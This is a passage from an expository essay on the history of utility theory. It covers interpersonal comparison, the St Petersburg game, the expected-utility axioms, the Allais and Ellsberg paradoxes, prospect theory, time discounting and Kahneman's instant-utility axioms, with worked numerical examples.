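Hicks (1939), in *Value and Capital*, traced his ideas to discussions at the London School of Economics under Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins had made the best-known case against comparing people's satisfactions.

Robbins argued that if two economists disagree about which of two baskets a man prefers, they can ask him or watch what he chooses. But they can't use these methods to settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Neither man can feel what the other feels, and their purchases show only how each ranks his own options. Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but thought that they rest on convention or moral judgement. He was disputing the argument that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor must increase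 total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to the rich.

The division of wealth that maximises total pleasure depends on how Ann's pleasure compares with Ben's. When they were dividing 10 units, with Ann's marginal gain at 12 − x and Ben's at 8 − y, total pleasure was greatest when Ben had 3 units. If we double Ben's numbers, his marginal gain becomes 16 − 2y and his best share rises to about 4.7. Ben would buy the same things for himself under either set of numbers, so his purchases can't show which set is right.

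Roy Harrod objected in 1938 that if economists may never compare people's gains, they can recommend almost nothing. Repealing a tariff on corn makes bread cheaper for most people but leaves some landlords poorer, so even the standard case for free trade weighs one person's gain against another's loss. Harrod's argument shows how much advice economists would have to give up if they insisted on a way to measure these gains and losses, though it doesn't provide one.

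In his response to Harrod later that year, Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's arithmetic because he believed himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the claim but did not think he could refute it scientifically. Edgeworth's hierarchy depends on the same kind of claim, so Robbins's doubt counts against Edgeworth's unequal shares as much as against the usual argument for equal ones.

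### The economists who kept measuring

Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) treated welfare in terms of people's satisfactions and argued that moving income from rich to poor usually increases total satisfaction. Edgeworth defended measurable utility by arguing that theories of taxation needed it. Hicks and Allen answered that economists could keep those theories as a special case by adding an explicit ethical assumption.

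Fisher himself returned to measuring utility. In 1892 he had suggested that statisticians might use food and manual labour as standards, since people are "much alike in their digestion and fatigue". In his contribution to *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* (1927), he assumed that the wants of different groups are "practically comparable" and tried to estimate marginal utility from family budgets. He hoped the result would help decide how steeply an income tax should rise. This was consistent with his earlier argument, which had shown only that a theory of prices does not need comparisons between people.

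Amartya Sen criticised the idea that economists can understand choice without asking about motives. In one of his examples, a woman at dinner politely declines the last apple in the basket, though she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices look inconsistent because she picks nothing over an apple in one case and the same apple over nothing in the other. Her behaviour makes sense once we know she is being polite, and we can then predict that she would take the last apple if she were eating alone.

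An economist can make the choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. But he needs to know the chooser's motive to see that this difference matters to her and that the colour of the basket doesn't. Sen also argued that people sometimes act out of commitment, even when doing so reduces their own welfare.

### A ranking as a model of human values

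An ordinal function can represent values that have nothing to do with pleasure. It can rank a soldier's duty above his comfort, or a promised visit to an aunt above a more enjoyable holiday, without assuming that doing one's duty or keeping a promise feels pleasant. This is an advantage over h for someone who wants to model everything a person cares about.

The same freedom means higher utility no longer implies a better life. If utility is pleasure and pleasure is good for people, more utility is good for them, other things being equal. But if utility represents preference, a man who buys a useless tonic because he believes it will cure him has satisfied his preference without benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, though some defend more refined versions of the view. One version counts only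 the preferences a person would have if she were well informed, but her actual purchases may not reveal those.

An ordinal function also can't be added up over time. Suppose the woman with £12 to spend is offered two plans. One gives her 6 packets of tea and 3 of coffee this week, and 1 of each next week. The other gives her 3 of each in both weeks. The first plan totals 18 + 1 = 19 under U, and the second totals 9 + 9 = 18. The totals under W are 2.89 and 4.39, so the order reverses, although U and W rank all single baskets the same way. Her choices between plans could help us decide between U and W only if we assume that she values a plan by adding up its weeks. Even then, they would reveal her decision utility rather than how she felt.

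Averages over uncertain outcomes have the same problem, as the choice between tea and sailing showed. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used people's choices among gambles to make differences in utility meaningful again, and Kahneman went back to measuring experience. Without either kind of information, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for a traveller's holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam show only the order in which she prefers them, and nobody could use them to work out where she would rank Lisbon.

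## Why maximise an expectation, and do people do it?

A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam may still not know whether to choose a certain trip to Bangkok or a raffle ticket that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses. Under the hedonic model, she should choose the option with the higher expected pleasure. Jevons defended this rule by appealing to the long run, but that argument doesn't justify the rule for someone who will choose only once.

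### The St Petersburg game

Mathematicians before Daniel Bernoulli valued a gamble at its expected payoff, the average of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. In his 1738 paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), Bernoulli argued that this rule can't be right for everyone. Suppose a very poor man has a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, but he would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

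Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas had devised a harder case. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if this happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance of the game ending on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected payoff is:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite, so by the usual rule Paul should refuse any price for his place in the game. Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell it for 20 ducats.

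Bernoulli's solution was to average utility instead of money. He assumed that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, so a ducat means half as much to someone twice as rich. If x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant:

dy = b dx/x

Adding up these small increases makes utility proportional to the logarithm of wealth. If Paul has nothing except the game, his expected utility, taking b as 1, is:

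½ log 1 + ¼ log 2 + ⅛ log 4 + 1/16 log 8 + … = (0 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) log 2 = log 2

That is the utility of 2 ducats, so the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to him. Bernoulli estimated that it would be worth about 4 ducats to a man who has 100, and about 6 to a man who has 1,000.

The same reasoning explains insurance. A Petersburg merchant is expecting a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, and the average loss is 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles should take on the risk. Both can gain from the contract, even though it lowers the merchant's expected wealth by 300 rubles.

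The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar theory by 1728, stated in terms of pleasure. He wrote that an enormous prize would please him no more than ten or twenty million ducats. If satisfaction instead grows with the square root of money, the game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the difficulty back. If the prize on toss n is e^(2ⁿ) ducats, its logarithm is 2ⁿ, so every possible toss adds 1 to Paul's expected utility and the sum is infinite again. An upper bound on utility prevents this, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that philosophers disagree about whether utility has one.

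The hedonic model has its own version of the problem. Bernoulli relied on money bringing less utility as it accumulates, but the thousandth hour at level 1 adds as much to V as the first. Suppose Peter gives Paul hours at level 1 instead of ducats. If there is no limit to how long Paul can live, V is infinite. If he can have at most 2²⁰ hours, about 120 years, the game is worth 11 hours. Its V is therefore higher than that of ten certain hours at level 1, even though Paul has a 75% chance of getting two hours or less. Someone who would rather have the ten hours is rejecting the average as a way to value the game, since the diminishing value of money can't explain her choice.

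### Four conditions on preference

Bernoulli changed what the old rule averaged without giving much of an argument for averaging. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and added a proof in the 1947 edition. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Write L ≿ M if she likes lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if she likes it more, and L ~ M if she is indifferent. Let pL + (1 − p)N stand for a lottery that gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. In a common modern form, the conditions are:

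- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p, between 0 and 1, at which M ~ pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

Completeness is hard to satisfy when the options differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A person might have no view on which is better without being irrational. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that she could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other conditions.

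The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a man prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, he will swap it for Bangkok, swap that for Cardiff, and then pay £10 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. He now has the ticket he started with and £10 less, and he can repeat the same trades.

Continuity rules out values that nothing can outweigh. Jevons's soldier violates it if he would not accept even a tiny risk of failing in his duty for any gain in comfort.

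Independence is the main justification for using the average. Suppose a woman prefers tea with a friend to a walk, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets her choice or has to go to the dentist. Her choice matters only if she avoids the dentist, and in that case she prefers tea, so she should still choose tea. The coin toss can never give her both tea and the dentist, whereas goods in a shopping basket can make each other more or less welcome because she consumes them together.

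### How to put Lisbon on the scale

We assign a utility of 1 to Cardiff, the traveller's best outcome, and 0 to Amsterdam, her worst. We then ask her what chance of going to Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be exactly as good as going to Bangkok for certain. If she answers three in four, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. If she answers one in two for Lisbon, its utility is 0.5.

Now offer her a lottery with an even chance of Bangkok or Lisbon. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and Lisbon with a one-in-two chance, and be no worse off by her own ranking. Her overall chance of Cardiff is then:

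½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625

She should therefore prefer this lottery to a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Any lottery over these cities can be reduced in the same way to a chance of Cardiff, and a larger chance is better. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. The argument concerns a single choice, so it avoids Jevons's appeal to the long run.

The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying the utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Lisbon 3, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, which leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged. Any other function u′ whose averages represent the same preferences has the form u′ = au + b, with a > 0. Squaring the original utilities, which is not a change of this form, would lower Bangkok to about 0.56 and wrongly rank it below a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff.

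Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, points out that maximising expected utility requires some of the axioms but not others. A person could do it without having preferences over every lottery the theorem needs, but not while violating transitivity or independence, because those follow from maximising an average. This makes independence a good condition to test.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

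Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but the woman deciding whether to sail has only her own opinion about the wind. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had shown in 1926 how choices could reveal opinions as well as utilities. He began with a statement that a person cares nothing about in itself and thinks as likely to be true as false. Suppose she is indifferent between two bets on it. One gives her A if the statement is true and D if it is false, and the other gives her B if it is true and C if it is false. Then:

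½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C), so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Bets of this kind let Ramsey compare differences in utility. Once he had utilities, he could use other bets to measure how strongly the person betting believed anything else.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, derived probabilities and utilities together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If the woman would rather bet on wind than on a fair coin landing heads, with the same prize for either bet, she considers wind more likely than not. Savage required her to make the same choice whatever the prize, provided she wants it. With his other axioms, this gives her exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

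### Is the new number a measure of pleasure?

Suppose the traveller's holidays would bring her total pleasures of 0 in Amsterdam, 9 in Bangkok and 16 in Cardiff, measured in some way that does not involve gambles. If she maximised expected pleasure, she would consider Bangkok as good as a 9 in 16 chance (about 56 per cent) of Cardiff, but she asks for 75 per cent. One function that fits her choices is the square root of pleasure, which gives 0, 3 and 4. She can satisfy all four axioms and maximise the expected value of this function, yet turn down gambles that offer more expected pleasure. Being cautious about pleasure itself is therefore consistent with the theorem but not with maximising V.

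In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg compared utility as Jevons and other early economists understood it with utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. To measure the older kind, a person judges whether one change would add more to her own satisfaction than another. To measure the newer kind, an observer watches her choose between gambles and uses the results to predict how she will choose between others. Both procedures can produce an interval scale, which is why economists called both kinds of utility measurable, but Ellsberg saw no reason to expect the two procedures to give the same numbers.

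The word "cardinal" still obscures the difference, because economists use "cardinal utility" for many formally distinct concepts, as Caldini (2020) observes in *On the notion of measurable utility*. One of these, which Ragnar Frisch axiomatised in 1926, doesn't require gambles. A person ranks changes, such as moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok, and if her ranking meets certain conditions, differences in utility are meaningful. Those differences still measure how much she wants a change, unless she is judging changes in her pleasure.

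Wedgwood describes two views of what a utility function represents. On the first, it only redescribes how a person ranks her options. On the second, it measures how strongly she prefers one option to another, which is a real fact about her mind. The second view is closer to Jevons's, though even a strong preference need not be for pleasure.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to rate the satisfaction of imaginary lives from 0 to 10, and to choose between a guaranteed life and a gamble on a better or worse one. Most people's utility curves rose more slowly at higher ratings, so they would give up some average satisfaction to avoid risk. The gambles were hypothetical, and satisfaction with a life is not the same as its total pleasure. Still, the result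 counts against assuming that a measure of well-being will behave like a utility function for choices under risk. Whether a scale derived from those choices would match one derived from trade-offs over time is a separate question.

### The choices that Allais proposed

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which he expected many people to violate independence. A lottery with 100 equally likely tickets makes the structure easy to see:

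| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. Offered C or D, they choose D, since the chance of winning is small either way and $5 million is much more than $1 million. In millions of dollars, the first preference implies:

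u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

The preference for D over C implies:

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The person's choices violate independence, which requires her to ignore what the other 89 tickets pay.

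Making utility rise more slowly with money, as Bernoulli did, can't reconcile the two choices with maximising expected utility, because the algebra holds for any u, including one that measures the total pleasure each sum of money would bring. Someone who makes both choices is therefore not maximising the expected pleasure of the prizes, whatever shape h has, unless the pleasure of a prize depends on what else she might have won.

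Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested a version of this problem in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of their 29 subjects (59 per cent) showed Allais's pattern.

Ellsberg found a different failure in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. Under Savage's theory, they would have to assign both red and black in the second urn probabilities below ½, but the two probabilities must sum to 1. Moscati and Zappia, in *Between Worlds*, stress that Ellsberg attributed such preferences to reasonable people who had thought about them. These preferences are also a problem for V, which needs a single probability for each outcome.

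### What Kahneman and Tversky asked

Daniel Kahneman and Tversky brought many such problems together in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They put hypothetical questions to students and university staff, most of them in Israel, where 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a typical family's monthly income. Between 68 and 95 people answered each of the following questions:

| Riskier option | Chose it | Safer option | Chose it |
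|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% | certain loss of 3,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 72% | 5 for certain | 28% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 17% | certain loss of 5 | 83% |
| Given 1,000, then a 50% chance of 1,000 more | 16% | Given 1,000, then 500 more | 84% |
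| Given 2,000, then a 50% chance of losing 1,000 | 69% | Given 2,000, then a loss of 500 | 31% |

People's answers to the questions about winning 3,000 or 4,000 violate independence in a simpler way than their answers to Allais's. Most people choose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, which implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8u(4,000) if we set u(0) at 0. Under independence, dividing both probabilities by four should not change their preference, but most people then choose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, which implies the opposite.

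In both of the last two questions, the safer option leaves a person with 1,500 and the riskier one with an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet most people choose the safer option when the outcomes are described as gains and the riskier one when they are described as losses. A utility function of final wealth, like Bernoulli's, cannot explain this difference.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people compare outcomes with a reference point, usually their present position. A value function v gives each gain or loss a number, with v(0) = 0. It rises more and more slowly as gains grow, so people prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average. It flattens as losses grow, which makes people willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss. It is steeper for losses than for gains, so someone may refuse an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100.

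A weighting function w replaces each probability with a decision weight. People give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. They give large probabilities too little weight, except that certainty keeps its full weight of 1. For a simple gamble, with x for each gain or loss and p for its probability, the value is:

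Σ w(p)v(x)

In a 1992 revision, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that, for a typical subject:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains

With these estimates, the value of 4,000 is 1,478 and that of 3,000 is 1,148. An 80 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.607, so the gamble on 4,000 is worth 898, less than the 1,148 for a certain 3,000. A 20 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.261, so that chance of 4,000 is worth 386. A 25 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.291, so that chance of 3,000 is worth 334. The preference reverses because going from certainty to 25 per cent reduces the weight much more than going from 80 to 20 per cent.

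The 1979 version implied that people might prefer a plainly worse option. A 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.186, so two separate 10 per cent chances count for 0.372, much more than a single 20 per cent chance. A person might therefore prefer a 10 per cent chance of £100 and another 10 per cent chance of £99 to a 20 per cent chance of £100. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people would notice and discard such options before weighing them. The 1992 version solved the problem by making an outcome's weight depend on its place in the ranking from best to worst.

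V could accommodate part of this theory, because people may feel changes more than levels, and x(t) can include what a person had yesterday. But V cannot accommodate a weight of 0.607 on an 80 per cent chance, because it requires the weight to be 0.8 however the outcomes feel.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). They reproduced the results for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were smaller than in the original and the questions were still hypothetical ones about money. Allais's pattern looks less robust. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed earlier experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), and found the pattern most likely when the prizes were large and hypothetical and the middle prize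 was close to the top one. So expected utility fails as a general description of choice, but the size and even the direction of a particular failure can depend on how the experimenter sets up the question.

### Are the violations mistakes?

Savage made the common choices himself when Allais put a version of the problem to him. He then set out the tickets in a table, saw that the last 89 didn't matter, and switched to C in the second pair. He compared this to correcting an error.

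This reply is convincing for the two questions with the same final amounts, since few people would defend choosing differently because the experimenter wrote "losing" instead of "more". It is less convincing for Allais's problem, because many of Slovic and Tversky's subjects kept to their choices after reading an argument for independence. That doesn't prove them right, but Savage can't call their choices slips that they would correct on reflection. Anyone who calls these choices mistakes also admits that people often don't maximise expected utility, and so defends only the claim that they should.

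### Counting regret as part of the outcome

Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and may regret it bitterly. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 probably expected nothing. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. Let u(0) = 0, u(1) = 10 and u(5) = 12, and let nothing with regret have a utility of −20. Then:

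A = 10

B = 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.9

C = 0.11 × 10 = 1.1

D = 0.10 × 12 = 1.2

A beats B and D beats C, as Allais expected. Economists can reconcile the choices in Sen's apple example in the same way.

An economist could explain away any violation of the axioms by finding some difference between two outcomes. The philosopher John Broome would limit this by distinguishing outcomes only when the difference gives a person a rational reason to prefer one to the other. This requires a judgement about which reasons are rational, which the axioms don't provide. The theorem also assumes that people have preferences over every combination of outcomes and probabilities, including a lottery that pays "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" to someone who was never offered one.

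Regret is easier for the hedonic model to handle because it is a feeling, so h should already include it. The −20 is then a prediction about how bad the disappointed gambler will feel and for how long. If someone measured her feelings and found that she was only mildly annoyed for a few minutes, regret would not explain her choice, though a mistaken fear of regret still might.

### Giving up independence

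Other theorists accept Allais's pattern and change the formula. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, surveyed the many theories that resulted. One of them, weighted utility, gives each outcome a weight g(x) as well as a utility:

U = Σ p g(x)u(x) / Σ p g(x)

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose winning nothing has a weight of 2 and the other prizes have a weight of 1, with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 10 and u(5) = 11.5. A is worth 10 and B about 9.95, while C is worth about 0.58 and D about 0.61. The extra weight on winning nothing lowers B's value below A's, but it lowers C and D by nearly the same proportion because both carry a large chance of winning nothing.

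Critics object that someone who violates independence may make plans she won't keep. Suppose a woman chooses D over C, but would rather have $1 million for certain than a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If the organiser announces that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, she will pay to swap D for C. She could avoid this by foreseeing the temptation and sticking to her plan, but she would have to turn down the option she then prefers. Whether that is irrational is part of a wider dispute over expected utility as a theory of rational agency. Mongin and Baccelli note that verdicts on the theory range from support to dismissal.

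The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a rule that lets a person give extra weight to the worse outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, the person starts with the value of the worse one and adds a fraction of the possible improvement. This fraction, r(p), depends on the probability p of getting the better outcome. The sailing trip brings a total pleasure of 3 without wind and 18 with it, so its value is:

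3 + r(p) × 15

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average, and an even chance of wind gives 10.5. If r(p) = p², the same chance gives only 6.75, and the probability of wind must be about 77 per cent, rather than 60, for sailing to be worth as much as tea. The woman can therefore still measure each afternoon by the area under her pleasure curve without judging a gamble by the average area.

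## When can the value of an experience be found by adding up its moments?

The hedonic model values an afternoon by the area under its pleasure curve. This is the right measure only if a given hour of pleasure adds the same value whatever the other hours are like. Economists made a similar assumption when they began to study saving, but they added up the utility of each year's consumption instead of the pleasure of each moment.

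### Adding up years

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He defined each year's utility as the enjoyment people get from what they consume minus the burden of their work, and added up all future years with equal weight. He wrote that giving less weight to later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came only from a weak imagination.

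A sum over endless years may be infinite, so Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a highest attainable level, which he called Bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it. His rule is that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption should equal the present shortfall. Suppose Bliss is 100 units of utility a year, the nation now enjoys 80, and another £1 million of spending would add 2 units. The nation should save £10 million a year.

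Samuelson gave later years less weight in *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). In yearly form, the discounted utility of a plan is:

u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

Here c₀ is what the person consumes this year, c₁ is what she consumes next year, and ρ is her discount rate. If ρ is 10 per cent, a year worth 100 units counts as 91 when it is one year away and 39 when it is ten years away. If ρ is zero, all years count equally, as they do in V.

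Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility and that his theory of planning was a by-product. If people maximise a discounted sum, we can infer their utility function from their plans, just as the shopper's plans for two weeks of tea and coffee could help us choose between xy and its logarithm.

Suppose a woman discounts future utility by 10 per cent a year, earns no interest, and divides her savings so that she spends £20,000 this year, £18,000 next year and £16,500 the year after. If this is her best plan, moving a pound from one year to another would not improve it. To make up for the discount, an extra pound must therefore add 1.1 times as much utility when she spends £18,000 as when she spends £20,000, and 1.21 times as much when she spends £16,500. From enough plans like this, we could work out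 her marginal utility at every level of spending, and so her utility function u, except for its zero and unit.

Choices between single payments reveal less about a person's utility function and discount rate. A man who likes £100 now as much as £110 in a year could have u(x) = x and a discount rate of 10 per cent, or u(x) = x² and a rate of 21 per cent. Both combinations rank all single payments the same way. Fievet notes that economists now accept that different pairs of utility function and discount rate can fit the same preferences over time, whereas Samuelson took the utility function as fixed.

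Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, say that economists adopted Samuelson's formula almost at once, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. Samuelson had called the assumption that people maximise such an integral "completely arbitrary", and had denied that utility, as he defined it, had any connection with welfare.

### Why people discount

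Economists before Samuelson had given several reasons why people care less about the future. In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae wrote that people save less when their lives are in danger, and gave sailors and soldiers as examples. He also thought that a pleasure within reach excites a person in a way that a distant one doesn't. Nassau Senior stressed the pain of forgoing an available enjoyment, and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants. Samuelson's formula combines all these reasons into one number, the discount rate.

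V can separate these reasons. The danger of dying lowers the probability of later pleasures, and the discomfort of waiting lowers h while the person waits. Failing to imagine next year's wants is a mistake about h. V excludes only what Frederick and colleagues call "time preference", which is preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. They use "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a later outcome.

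### What a sum requires

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from conditions on how a person ranks streams of consumption. He wanted to show that under certain conditions a person must be impatient. Frederick and colleagues observe that economists mostly took his result as support for the discounting formula, though he did not claim it was realistic.

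His conditions include a form of separability. *Separability*, a chapter from a course on decision theory, explains it through a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in the same year. Suppose a person can rank all streams of three or more days without going in a circle. A sum of daily values can represent her ranking if and only if the ranking is strongly separable, meaning that how she ranks what happens on some of the days never depends on what happens on the others.

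A person can always prefer more pleasure on any given day and still have preferences that no sum over days can represent. Suppose a woman likes steadiness, and we write her pleasure on Friday, Saturday and Sunday as a list. She prefers (5, 5, 5) to (3, 8, 5), but she prefers (3, 8, 8) to (5, 5, 8). Sunday is the same within each pair, so it drops out when we compare sums. A sum can then match her first preference only if two days at 5 are worth more than a 3 followed by an 8, and her second only if they are worth less, so no sum can match both.

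Discounting at a constant rate also requires stationarity, which means that if she prefers one stream to another, she must still prefer it when both start a day later and the same extra day comes first. The trade-off between Tuesday and Wednesday must then match the trade-off between Monday and Tuesday, so each day counts for a fixed fraction δ of the day before. In the yearly formula, the corresponding fraction is 1/(1 + ρ).

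Samuelson and Koopmans both doubted that consumption is separable over time. For example, yesterday's wine affects whether a person wants wine or milk today. V is compatible with this because h depends on the person's whole situation, including what they drank yesterday. But V rules out preferring steady pleasure to fluctuating pleasure with the same total. Frederick and colleagues treat indifference between the two as a separate assumption, and found that economists had rarely discussed it.

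### Plans that people abandon

Suppose a man would rather have £100 now than £105 tomorrow, but would also rather have £105 in 11 days than £100 in 10 days. With a constant daily factor δ, these preferences require:

u(100) > δu(105) and δ¹¹u(105) > δ¹⁰u(100)

Dividing the second inequality by δ¹⁰ gives δu(105) > u(100), which contradicts the first. If his tastes stay the same, he will also abandon his plan, because in ten days £100 will be available at once and he will take it.

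Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He showed that a person whose discounting depends only on delay is certain to keep to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate. Otherwise she may keep changing her mind without noticing the pattern. If she foresees these changes, she can bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens, or choose the best plan she will follow.

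One formula that produces the reversal divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in days. If k is 0.08, £105 tomorrow is worth £97.20 now, less than £100. For the later pair, £105 is worth £55.90 and £100 is worth £55.60. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that it gives people a basic reason to mistrust their future selves.

Richard Thaler found evidence against a constant rate in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981). He asked people to imagine winning $15, and to name the later sum that would be as good as getting the money at once. Their median answers were:

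| Delay | Sum as good as $15 now | Implied annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | 345% |
| One year | $50 | 120% |
| Ten years | $100 | 19% |

The annual rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later sum to the earlier one, divided by the delay in years. For one month this is 12 × log(20/15), or 345 per cent. If people discounted at a constant rate and valued these sums in proportion to their size, the three rates would be the same. In another set of questions, people wanted $60 to wait a year instead of taking $15 now, a rate of 139 per cent, but only $4,000 to wait a year instead of taking $3,000, a rate of 29 per cent.

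These answers are weak evidence about how people weigh pleasure over time. The winnings were imaginary, and a person may want extra money because she doubts the payment will arrive. She also doesn't have to spend money on the day she gets it. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should compare sums of money using the market's interest rate, however impatient she is for pleasure. Frederick and colleagues also report that the estimates vary enormously between studies, and that people often see nothing wrong with choices that violate the discounted utility model.

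Someone who maximises V won't abandon a plan simply because time has passed. The pleasure she has already had is the same whatever she does next, and the weight on each remaining hour is still 1.

### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues applied separability to instant utility instead of consumption. They described an experience by its utility profile, the level of instant utility at each point from start to finish. An experience can have separate parts, such as a safari in Kenya and the evenings later spent showing the slides. Joining the parts' profiles end to end gives a single profile for the whole experience.

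They measured each profile by stopwatch instead of by calendar, so the date of a pleasure can't affect its value. They then asked how a person, or an observer acting on her behalf, should rank profiles, and proposed three axioms:

- Neutral profiles: joining a neutral stretch to a profile, with instant utility at zero throughout, leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Monotonicity in instant utility: raising instant utility at any time never lowers total utility.
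- Monotonicity in total utility: replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

The last axiom contains the separability assumption. If f is better than g, then for any k, f followed by k is better than g followed by k, and k followed by f is better than k followed by g.

Write y(t) for the measured level of instant utility at time t. Theorem 1 states that a complete, transitive and suitably continuous ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders profiles by:

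∫ v(y(t)) dt

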